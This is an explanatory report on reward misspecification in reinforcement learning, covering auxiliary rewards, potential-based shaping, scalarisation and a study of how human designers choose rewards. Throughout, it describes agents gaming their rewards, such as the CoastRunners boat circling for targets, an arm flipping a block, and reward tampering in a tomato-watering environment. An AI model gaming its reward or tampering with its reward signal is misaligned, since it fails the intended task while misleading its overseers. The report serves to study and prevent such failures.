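# Reward misspecification from unreliable priors: why agents over-collect auxiliary rewards and fail the task

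## What does it mean for a reward to rest on an unreliable prior?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score, the reward, which people design. A reward is misspecified when an agent can score well while doing the intended job badly. Side rewards are a common cause. Designers add points for something that usually accompanies success, or for a desirable extra such as brevity, and decide in advance how much those points count. These choices rely on a prior belief about the task. If that belief is wrong, the highest score may go to an agent that collects the side reward and fails the task.

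OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its movement to knock each one over as it came back. It caught fire, hit other boats and travelled the wrong way along the track, yet its score was on average 20 per cent above that of human players and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

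Some vocabulary makes the case easier to take apart. At each step the agent is in a state (for the boat, roughly, its position and which targets are standing) and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that leads from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Training pushes the policy towards a high return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

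$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the value of later rewards fades. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 of a point now. A policy is optimal if it has the highest expected return (the average over random outcomes), whether or not it finishes a race.

Where designers use a side reward, the reward at each step usually has two parts:

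$$R = R_P + w R_A$$

$R_P$ is the primary reward, given for doing the task itself. $R_A$ is the auxiliary reward, given for something else, either to speed up learning or to encourage a desirable property. The weight $w$ sets how much the two rewards count relative to each other. Combining several rewards into one number like this is called scalarisation.

CoastRunners fits the formula a little awkwardly. By OpenAI's account, the score came entirely from the targets, so $R_P$ was zero throughout and no choice of $w$ could have helped. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) instead describes the targets as a shaping reward, which is given along the way to make the goal easier to learn, and says that this reward changed the optimal policy from racing to circling. (Shaping rewards can do that unless they are potential-based, meaning that each one is a difference in some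 function of the state.) OpenAI ran the experiment, so its account is the safer one on what the agent received. But the targets were meant to stand in for racing, as Krakovna and colleagues describe.

### Four assumptions behind a side reward

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution held before seeing the evidence. Designers rarely write one down for a reward. Instead, they start training with looser assumptions about how the auxiliary reward relates to the task, how much it should weigh, and how easily an agent can earn it. This report calls those assumptions the designer's prior. Krakovna and colleagues remark that such assumptions are often details that never occurred to the designer.

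The most basic assumption is that the auxiliary quantity correlates with task success. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case where researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down on the table, which raised its bottom face without stacking it.

A designer also assumes that the weight $w$ on the auxiliary reward is right. The online study notes *3.2 Goals and Rewards* recommend a reward for chess of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with nothing for captures, because an agent rewarded for captures may take pieces and lose the game. The danger depends on $w$. At 0.05 a capture, losing after taking twelve pieces scores −0.4 and winning after taking one scores 1.05, so the win correctly scores higher. At 0.2 a capture, the loss scores 1.4 and the win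 only 1.2. Captures do tend to go with winning, so the link between the auxiliary quantity and the task is sound in both versions, which differ only in $w$.

Another assumption is that an agent cannot earn the same reward repeatedly. Leike and colleagues built a boat race to isolate this assumption in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses the same race and gives its rules. The agent moves round a track with four arrow tiles on a 5 × 5 grid. It loses 1 point with every step and gains 3 when it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. It can therefore step onto one tile, step off and step on again, gaining a net 1 point for each pair of moves. Over an episode of 200 steps, this earns about 100 points without taking the boat round the track.

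Finally, designers tend to assume that the auxiliary reward is no easier to earn than the primary one. The weight sets only how much each reward counts once earned. Training tends to favour whatever raises the total soonest, so a learner may pick up the easier reward long before it makes headway on the harder one. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews methods for fitting language models to human preferences, reports that optimising a single combined reward favours the sub-objectives that are easy to optimise. It lists completeness versus conciseness as one conflict between objectives.

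In CoastRunners, the assumption about repetition failed because the targets reappeared. This caused the assumption that score goes with racing to fail too. That assumption was reasonable, since the two presumably do go together for a player who follows the course, but it failed for a way of playing that nobody at OpenAI had pictured. The other two assumptions, about the targets' weight and difficulty relative to finishing, hardly apply because the game had no finishing reward. If it had also given a finishing bonus, the weight would have mattered a great deal, and so would the fact that an agent can stumble on a target by chance far sooner than on a finish line.

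### Over-collection and purpose violation

Saying that the boat collected too much requires a standard of "enough". That standard has to be the task metric, the measure by which the designer would judge success, whether or not the agent ever trains on it. The score cannot be the standard, because the boat scored very well. *AI Safety Gridworlds* explicitly separates the two by giving each environment a reward, which the agent sees, and a performance function, which the agent does not see and the researchers use to evaluate it. In the boat race, the performance function adds points for every clockwise move and subtracts them for every counter-clockwise one, so stepping on and off a tile leaves the total at zero.

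Let $M(\pi)$ be the task metric that a policy $\pi$ achieves and $A(\pi)$ the auxiliary reward that it gathers. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the best $M$ or, if several tie, the one among them that gathers the least auxiliary reward. An agent over-collects when it gathers more auxiliary reward than $\pi^*$ would, so that $A(\pi) > A(\pi^*)$. Purpose violation is over-collection that also lowers $M$ below what the agent could have reached.

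An agent can over-collect without committing a purpose violation. Suppose a boat can win its race by an inside line with 10 targets on it or by an outside line with 25, and the designer cares only about winning. An agent that takes the outside line and wins has over-collected by 15 targets but harmed nothing. If the designer cares about finishing time instead, and the outside line takes four seconds longer, the same behaviour is a purpose violation. Whether the agent went wrong therefore depends on the designer's metric, and a designer who hasn't chosen one can't tell.

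It also depends on what the agent could have done. A boat that could never have learned to steer the course loses nothing by circling. The cleanest check is to train the same kind of agent directly on the task metric and compare. The Hessian Null Space work does this in the gridworld with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Agents trained on the hidden score behave well, while an agent trained only on the visible reward finds the exploit on its own. OpenAI's post has no such comparison for CoastRunners. It is known that people finish the race, which is good evidence that the course can be finished but weaker evidence that the agent could have learned to finish it.

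Purpose violation is one form of reward hacking, the wider term for scoring higher on the specified reward while doing worse by the true objective. Reward tampering and goal misgeneralisation look similar from the outside. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the reward signal or the observations behind it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a tomato-watering environment where a bucket can make every tomato appear watered. The boat in the lagoon, by contrast, hit real targets and didn't interfere with the scoring. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the agent learns a different goal that coincided with it during training and pursues that goal when circumstances change.

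### Can one number express a purpose?

All of this assumes that a right reward exists and that the designer missed it. Some researchers doubt that such a reward exists. If a task's purpose cannot be expressed as a single number, every value of $w$ is wrong.

The optimistic position is the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar (single-number) signal. But in the *Reinforcement Learning* lecture slides, Sutton and Barto ask whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of a goal and answer, "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

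On one reading, the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the goal is one particular policy, with a definite action for each state, the designer can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes that action and −1 otherwise. But a designer who could write that policy down would not need a learning agent. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) also object that, in practice, training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so a useful reward has to rank mediocre policies correctly too.

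When a reward has to do more than pick out a single policy, a suitable Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest state and action, may not exist. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves this for some tasks. In one of its examples, an agent passes through two rooms and can press a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants different colours in the two rooms, in either order. For red-then-blue to beat red-then-red, blue must have a higher reward than red in the second room. For blue-then-red to beat blue-then-blue, red must have a higher reward than blue in that same room, so no reward based only on the current room and button can meet both conditions. Including the first choice in the agent's state solves the problem, because the reward can then depend on that choice.

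Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. A Markov reward that matches those preferences exists if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. Having no view is not allowed.
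2. Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle.
3. Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it stays so when each is mixed with the same chance of C.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the gap in preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on that event alone.

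The first four are the classical von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational choice. The fifth is new and is the one the two-room task violates. The theorem also covers the case that matters for reward design, where the preferences belong to a designer and the agent is a separate learner.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue the other side. They were responding to *Reward is enough*, in which Silver, Singh and colleagues went further than Sutton and proposed that maximising reward suffices to produce most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence. Silver, Singh and colleagues had also noted that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums cannot reach every sensible compromise. For example, a self-driving taxi might have three available policies. The first scores 10 for speed and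 0 for safety, the second 0 and 10, and the third 4 and 4. With a weight $w$ on safety, the totals are $10$, $10w$ and $4 + 4w$. The balanced policy beats the fast one only if $w$ is above 1.5, and beats the safe one only if $w$ is below two-thirds, so it never has the highest total. (Tossing a coin between the extremes would average 5 and 5, which is higher than the balanced policy's scores, but every trip would still be either dangerous or too slow to be useful.) Vamplew and colleagues also raise lexicographic goals, such as "finish the race first, and only then care about targets", which a scalar value cannot in general represent.

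Skalse and Abate proved a formal version of the point about weighted sums. If a goal ranks policies by their expected returns on several rewards, a single Markov reward in the same environment can reproduce that ranking only if some linear weighting of those rewards does. A designer who wants a single reward must therefore use something of the form $R_P + wR_A$. Apart from degenerate cases, such a reward cannot reproduce the rankings given by lexicographic goals, goals about the worst-performing objective or goals with a threshold ("maximise speed once safety reaches this level"). The theorem is about reproducing the whole ranking, though, and in a finite environment a large enough weight on finishing will still put the right policy at the top.

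The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Bowling and colleagues do not claim that every goal satisfies their axioms, and most of the multi-objective counterexamples are goals that violate one. If finishing the task outranks collecting any number of targets, no chance of extra targets can make up for a risk of not finishing, which violates continuity. Constraints violate independence. Suppose the taxi must have an expected safety margin of at least zero, and compare plan A (speed 1, margin 0) with plan B (speed 3, margin −1). A is preferred because B is not permitted. If each is mixed half-and-half with plan C (speed 0, margin +1), both mixtures are permitted and the one with B is preferred because it is faster, so the ranking reverses. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) similarly argues that constrained goals defeat the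 reward hypothesis but that having several drives does not, because a fixed function can combine the drives and the state can include any weights that vary with context.

Researchers still disagree about whether goals that break the axioms are defective or just ordinary. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) lean towards ordinary. They note that the completeness axiom leaves no room for values that some philosophers think incomparable, such as happiness and justice, and that the independence axiom excludes familiar kinds of caution about risk. They would keep scalar reward but have designers learn what they give up by using it.

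CoastRunners gives little support to the case for multi-objective rewards. A single number for finishing position or time would have ranked racing above circling, so the designers just chose the wrong scalar. Vamplew and colleagues also make a more relevant argument, that even where a suitable scalar exists, people will struggle to find it. They think people will usually do better to specify several rewards separately and choose the trade-off afterwards, when they can inspect and revise it. That is plausible, but they don't test it, and someone still has to choose the trade-off based on beliefs about the task.

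According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most studies that train language models on several objectives still reduce the rewards to a single number. Some adjust the weights during training. Others use a fixed linear sum, so the designer has to choose $w$ before training starts.

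## When does an auxiliary reward become worth more than the task?

A designer who fixes the auxiliary reward $w$ before training needs to know how large it can be before an agent gets more reward by neglecting the task than by doing it. This limit can be calculated exactly in a small example. Suppose an item worth $w$ reappears every 5 steps, much like the targets in CoastRunners, and an agent can circle and collect it indefinitely. Finishing the task takes 50 steps, gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and there are no items on the way.

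An agent that circles forever earns $w$ after 5 steps, again after 10, and so on, so its return is

$$w(\gamma^5 + \gamma^{10} + \gamma^{15} + \dots) = \frac{w\gamma^5}{1-\gamma^5}$$

Going straight to the finish is worth $10\gamma^{50}$. Circling is therefore better when

$$w > 10\gamma^{45}(1-\gamma^5)$$

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Value of circling forever | Value of finishing | Circling wins if $w$ is above |
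|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.44$w$ | 0.05 | 0.036 |
| 0.99 | 19.4$w$ | 6.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.999 | 199.4$w$ | 9.51 | 0.048 |

A weight of 0.1 is safe at only one of these three discount factors, 0.99. At 0.9, the finish is so distant that its 10 points are discounted to 0.05, and even a trivial item is worth more. At 0.999, the finish keeps nearly all its value, but so do the next few dozen items. The threshold peaks at about 0.39, when $\gamma$ is 0.979, and an item worth more than that makes circling optimal at every discount factor. Designers often choose $\gamma$ to make learning fast or stable rather than to reflect how much they value the finish. If they test a weight of 0.1 at 0.99 and later raise $\gamma$ to 0.999, circling can become optimal even though $w$ hasn't changed.

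Here, an agent gains nothing by circling for a while and then finishing. If circling forever is worth $L$ and finishing directly is worth $F$, then $k$ laps followed by the finish are worth $(1-\gamma^{5k})L + \gamma^{5k}F$, which always lies between $L$ and $F$. The best policy is therefore either to finish directly or to circle forever. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it collects no items when $w$ is 0.30 and never finishes when $w$ is 0.32.

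These thresholds describe the best policy, but an agent that finds the easier reward first may learn a worse one. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark for learning trade-offs between objectives, reports that objectives with sparse (seldom received) rewards can be hard to optimise alongside others. A weight below the threshold removes the incentive to circle forever but doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to reach the finish.

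### With a time limit

Many training setups end each episode after a fixed number of steps. Suppose the limit is 200 steps and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). Going straight to the finish earns 10, circling for 150 steps and then finishing earns $30w + 10$, and circling for all 200 steps earns $40w$.

Waiting before finishing yields more reward than going straight to the finish for any positive $w$. Never finishing yields more than waiting only if $40w > 30w + 10$, which means $w > 1$. A designer who compared only going straight to the finish, which yields 10, with never finishing, which yields $40w$, would put the threshold at $w = 0.25$ and miss the delay that happens below it.

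At $w = 0.1$, the best policy collects 30 items and crosses the finish line at step 200 instead of step 50. This over-collection is harmless if the designer cares only that the agent finishes, but it is a purpose violation if finishing time matters. When $w > 1$, the agent abandons the task, which is a purpose violation on either metric.

Delay can also cause failure when the journey is unpredictable. By staying for one more item, the agent gains $w$ but risks losing 10, so the item is worth up to a $w/10$ chance of missing the finish, or 5 per cent at $w = 0.5$. The designer would see an agent that usually finishes, but only at the last moment, and sometimes runs out of time.

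Rewarding each item only once stops the agent from circling but can still distort its behaviour. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and a one-time item lies at the end of a detour that takes 5 steps out and 5 back. The detour increases the agent's return if $w$ is above about 0.61. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions generated by language models, likewise notes that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes, while a one-time milestone bonus avoids this accumulation but can still change which course of action scores best.

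### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Tuning $w$ is one way to avoid these problems. Another is to design the auxiliary reward so that the agent can't earn anything extra by going round in a loop.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) gives the standard example of a reward that breaks this rule. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. They remark, in a passage quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), that the reward function rewarded this behaviour. A circle of radius 20 metres takes the bicycle 40 metres closer to a distant goal and then 40 metres further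 away, so the agent was rewarded for the approach and lost nothing for the retreat.

Klassen simplifies the problem to a bicycle moving along a short chain of positions. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. A round trip therefore earns 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat it without limit. Subtracting 3 points for each move away from the goal fixes this, because a round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

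Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's chain, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, rising towards the goal. In its humanoid-walking experiments, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares a direct reward, based on the current value of $\Phi$ at every step, with a potential-based version, based on improvement in $\Phi$.

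Over a journey of $T$ steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all but the first and last cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

A loop ends where it began, so without discounting the two remaining terms cancel too. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, says that no cycle gives a net benefit. With discounting, a loop of $n$ steps adds $(\gamma^n - 1)\Phi(s)$, which is positive if the potential is negative. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal and the agent is 20 units away. A five-step loop at $\gamma = 0.99$ earns about 0.98, but the shaping rewards still to come are then worth 19.02 instead of 20, so the agent has only collected some of them earlier. Over an infinite horizon, the total discounted shaping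 reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does.

The theorem of Ng and colleagues follows from this. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Adding $F$ changes it to

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Potential-based shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the optimal policies stay the same whatever potential the designer chose. As Klassen points out, the same subtraction applies to every policy, not just the optimal one, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original.

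For the guarantee to hold, several conditions must be met:

- The discount factor in $F$ must match the one the agent uses for its return. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, notes that people sometimes skip the discount in practice. If they do, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, then a step that raises the potential by 1 followed by a step back leaves a profit of 0.01, because the loss comes later than the gain.
- If there is no discounting, Klassen's version of the theorem requires an end state that the agent cannot leave and that gives no further reward. Every policy must reach that state eventually.
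- If episodes have a finite length, every state in which one can end must have potential zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes this condition from work by Grześ.

The last condition is easy to overlook, but the 200-step example shows why it matters. Let the potential be $w$ times the number of items collected so far. Without discounting, each item gives the agent a reward of $w$, as before. When the episode ends, the potential drops to zero and the agent loses everything it gained from the items. If the designer leaves out that final deduction, the agent keeps $w$ for every item and has the same incentive to delay as before.

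A potential can still reward milestones. Ng and colleagues tested a grid in which an agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Klassen gives their potential as $-\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}t$, where $n$ is the number of subgoals reached and $t$ is the estimated number of steps to reach the goal directly. Each flag raises the potential by $t/5$. The agent cannot earn this increase twice for the same flag because $n$ never falls. A complete episode earns the same total shaping reward whatever route the agent takes.

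Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward that is not potential-based may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. As Parr explains, for each such reward there is some environment in which it changes the optimal policy, but that environment need not be the designer's own. Lecture notes titled *Reward Shaping* call the converse partial, since the proof assumes that the transition dynamics are "complete". The item worth 0.1 is not potential-based, yet at $\gamma = 0.99$ it does not change the optimal policy. A designer who adds such a reward therefore has to check whether it changes the optimal policy in their own environment.

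### What the guarantee leaves out

A bad potential can still waste a lot of training time. Wiewiora showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing a learner's starting estimates. He compared two agents that use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of $Q^*(s,a)$. One receives the shaping reward, and the other instead has $\Phi(s)$ added to its initial estimates. Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates, and under nearly all the usual ways of choosing actions they also behave identically. The potential therefore acts as an initial estimate that experience can correct. Wiewiora warns that starting estimates below the true values can make the time needed to find a goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Parr's warning is milder: a terrible potential slows learning and misdirects exploration, but the damage is limited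 because the optimal policy does not change.

This is very useful when the auxiliary reward is only a hint. The designer's prior can be badly wrong about which states are promising, which wastes time.

Potential-based shaping doesn't help when the designer wants the auxiliary quantity itself, for example when each collected item has real value, or when the quantity is brevity or fuel saved. Suppose two routes take equally long and one passes ten items. A designer who values the items wants the agent to take that route, but under potential-based shaping the two routes tie because the shaping terms cancel. Any reward that reliably breaks the tie has to change which policies are optimal, and the theorem rules that out for potential-based shaping. The designer therefore still has to choose $w$ and deal with the thresholds that come with it.

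### Shaping for language-model agents

Language models have renewed interest in the theorem because they can now supply the hints. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) turns a language model's feedback into a potential. In Text2Reward and Eureka, by contrast, a language model writes the reward function, and the paper warns that these rewards can change the optimal policy when the model gets the specification wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* uses a model that handles both images and text, and revises the potential throughout training. It cites a result from Devlin and Kudenko that the theorem's guarantee still holds when the potential changes in this way. Potentials are therefore a sensible way to use the judgement of a model that isn't fully trusted.

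*PGPO* (2026) trains the language-model agent itself, in tasks where the agent takes many turns and learns only at the end whether it succeeded. It adds a potential-difference term and uses separate discount factors for the return and for that term. The classical cancellation works only if the two factors are equal.

Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, apply the theorem to an agent's harness, the software around a language model that decides when the model should look something up, check its work, revise or submit. They prove that potential-based rewards leave the best harness policy unchanged if the final potential is zero. They also prove that a bonus for an action such as checking can change the best policy. Checking usually goes with good work, but a bonus for it can make unnecessary checks worthwhile. Their experiments set the potential to zero everywhere and reward only the final result,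 so the reported gains are not evidence of how well shaping works.

The zero-at-the-end condition is a problem for the claim in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) that a bonus for the quality of a language model's reasoning leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The paper treats the bonus as a potential that starts at zero with the question, so the differences in potential add up to the bonus for the finished response, which the model receives. Under the classical theorem, the finished response is the end state and its potential should be zero, so the cancellation alone doesn't support the claim. A bonus that remains in the total reward is an ordinary auxiliary reward, and its weight can affect which policy is optimal.

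### Trade-offs that no weight selects

So far, the question has been which values of $w$ are too high. When the designer wants some of both rewards, there may be no right value. The taxi with one balanced policy was an example of this, and the same thing can happen to a task with a side reward. Suppose an agent has three policies:

| Policy | Task score | Items | Total at $w = 0.9$ | Total at $w = 1$ | Total at $w = 1.1$ |
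|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Detour | 7 | 2 | 8.8 | 9 | 9.2 |
| Circle | 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

The detour is never the best policy, though a designer might reasonably prefer it. It beats the sprint only if $w$ is above 1.5, and it beats circling only if $w$ is below 0.875. As $w$ rises past 1, the best policy switches from the sprint, which collects nothing, to circling, which neglects the task completely. A designer who sees too few items collected and raises $w$ slightly gets no warning before the switch.

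None of the three policies beats another on both task score and items, so all three are Pareto optimal and together form the Pareto front. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain geometrically why a weighted sum misses some of this front. If the task score is plotted on one axis and items on the other, all the points with the same weighted total for a given $w$ lie on a straight line. The best policy is the last point this line touches as it slides outwards. That point is always on the edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. The detour lies inside the line from sprint to circle, so no weight makes it the best policy. If it collected 4 items instead of 2, it would lie outside that line and be the best policy for any weight between 0.75 and about 1.17.

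As with the coin toss in the taxi example, the dent disappears if the agent may choose its policy at random. An agent that sprints 70 per cent of the time and circles the other 30 averages 7 for the task and 3 items, which beats the detour. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that linear weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies can be stochastic. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) relies on the same fact to justify using linear weights. The limit therefore applies to deterministic policies, and to designers who care about each run, not just the average. The weight also cannot pick out the 70–30 mixture, because at $w = 1$ every mixture of sprinting and circling scores 10, and training could settle on any of them.

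This affects how to read the work on language models, whose outputs are normally random. Lu and colleagues argue that fixed weights fail there because the relation between a model's parameters and its scores is non-convex. That can make training harder, but it doesn't by itself put dents in the front. They trained the model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The simpler of their two methods multiplies the whole weighted reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, depending on whether the latest version of the model has extended the front. With weights that favoured accuracy, and using the training algorithm GRPO, average accuracy along the front rose from 0.832 to 0.850 and average length fell from 701 to 619 tokens. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.825. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change the ratio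 between the weights, so it can't make a weighted sum prefer a policy in a dent. The improvements therefore seem to come from better training.

Non-linear formulas can select the detour. One of them, Tchebycheff scalarisation, selects the policy whose largest shortfall from the best score on any objective is smallest. The detour's largest shortfall is 8, in items, compared with 10 for each of the other two policies. *GraphAllocBench* found a smoothed version more robust than weighted sums on fronts with dents, though it still had trouble when the front was also broken into separate pieces.

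A drawback of using a non-linear function of the reward totals is that it doesn't split into the reward now plus the value of what follows, which is how standard algorithms estimate an action's value. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a small example with random outcomes, where the designer wants to reach a threshold on one objective and then take as little time as possible. Applying that rule to the average value of each action leads to a policy that is worse than another available policy on one objective and no better on the other. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a different problem with PPO, which limits the size of each update. A formula that approximates the maximum of several objectives can concentrate the update on one of them and raise its size well above the intended limit.

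Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, identify another fault of weighted sums, which is that a high score on one objective can hide a severe violation of another. They recommend hard constraints or strict priorities for requirements that should not be traded off against other objectives. In the 200-step example, requiring the agent to finish would stop it from abandoning the task, whatever the weights. The agent would still collect 30 items first, unless the designer also limited the finishing time.

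## Why do designers get the weights wrong?

A designer can work out the highest safe weight in a small example with a few lines of algebra, but real tasks are seldom that simple. Most designers instead choose some weights, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on training driving agents by reinforcement learning and asked some of the researchers how they had designed their rewards. The teams behind eight publications described their process, and all eight had written a weighted sum and then changed its weights or terms by hand until the agent drove satisfactorily. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

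This method could work well. A designer's prior about the weights may be poor at first, but each training run provides some evidence about it. Booth and colleagues watched 30 people go through the process to see how it turned out.

### Thirty designers and a small grid

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 0.1 chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking doesn't directly add to this metric, but an agent that never drinks will soon be unable to eat.

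A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues write them in the order [hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty], so the task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Every available algorithm could learn from that reward, yet 97 per cent of the participants added other rewards or penalties.

The participants were 17 PhD students and 7 advanced undergraduates from four American research universities. Passing an in-depth course on reinforcement learning was enough to qualify as an expert. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and the top ten earned a $10 bonus. The final reward had to work wherever the food and water were. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

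Booth and colleagues then computed an approximately optimal policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed as often as the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1] did. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 16 participants, or 53 per cent, had written a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout. Bad luck in training can't explain these failures, because the policies were computed from the rewards rather than learned by a particular agent.

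Most participants (83 per cent) chose their reward values by judging how good it is to be in each state. P25 gave 1 to the best state and −1 to the worst, reasoned that it is better to be free of thirst than free of hunger, and arrived at [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. The best policy for that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. P28 set the extremes the same way and decided to "just assign some arbitrary small value" to one of the states in between.

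As a ranking of states, P25's numbers are sensible. But the algorithm adds the rewards up over time, so what matters is how many steps the agent can spend in each state. An illustration with made-up numbers shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the reward is −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being fed and not thirsty, and that food and water are 4 steps apart. An agent that does the task goes round a cycle:

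| Part of the cycle | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating until thirst arrives | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Walking to the water | 4 | −1 | −4 |
| Drinking | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Walking back to the food | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Whole cycle | 19 | 0.53 on average | 10 |

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking averages a reward of 0.8 per step if drinking always prevents thirst. If thirst still arrives on one step in ten, with a reward of −1 each time, the average is 0.62. Both exceed the feeding cycle's average of 10/19, or about 0.53. By the task metric, the feeding agent is fed on about 105 of the 200 steps and the drinking agent on none. The four reward values put the states in a reasonable order but still produce a severe purpose violation.

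For simplicity, the calculation uses the average length of a meal, counts the meal's last step as thirst-free, and ignores discounting, the start of the episode and the cut-off at step 200. It also assumes that the agent never becomes thirsty on the walk back. There is a 34 per cent chance that it does, and it must then turn round without eating. Correcting this last assumption would make feeding even less rewarding.

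The safe weight also depends on the layout. If food and water are $d$ steps apart and being hungry but not thirsty pays $b$, staying at the water (with drinking always preventing thirst) beats the feeding cycle when

$$b > \frac{10-d}{10+d}$$

The limit is 0.54 when the distance is 3 steps and 0.05 when it is 9, the shortest and longest distances in the 4 × 4 grid that 18 of the participants used. P25's 0.3 falls between these limits. The formula becomes less accurate as the distance grows, but it shows why a reward like this can work in one layout and fail in another. These rewards contain the right quantities in the wrong proportions, an error known as misweighting. The right proportions depend on travel times, which people don't think about when they rank states.

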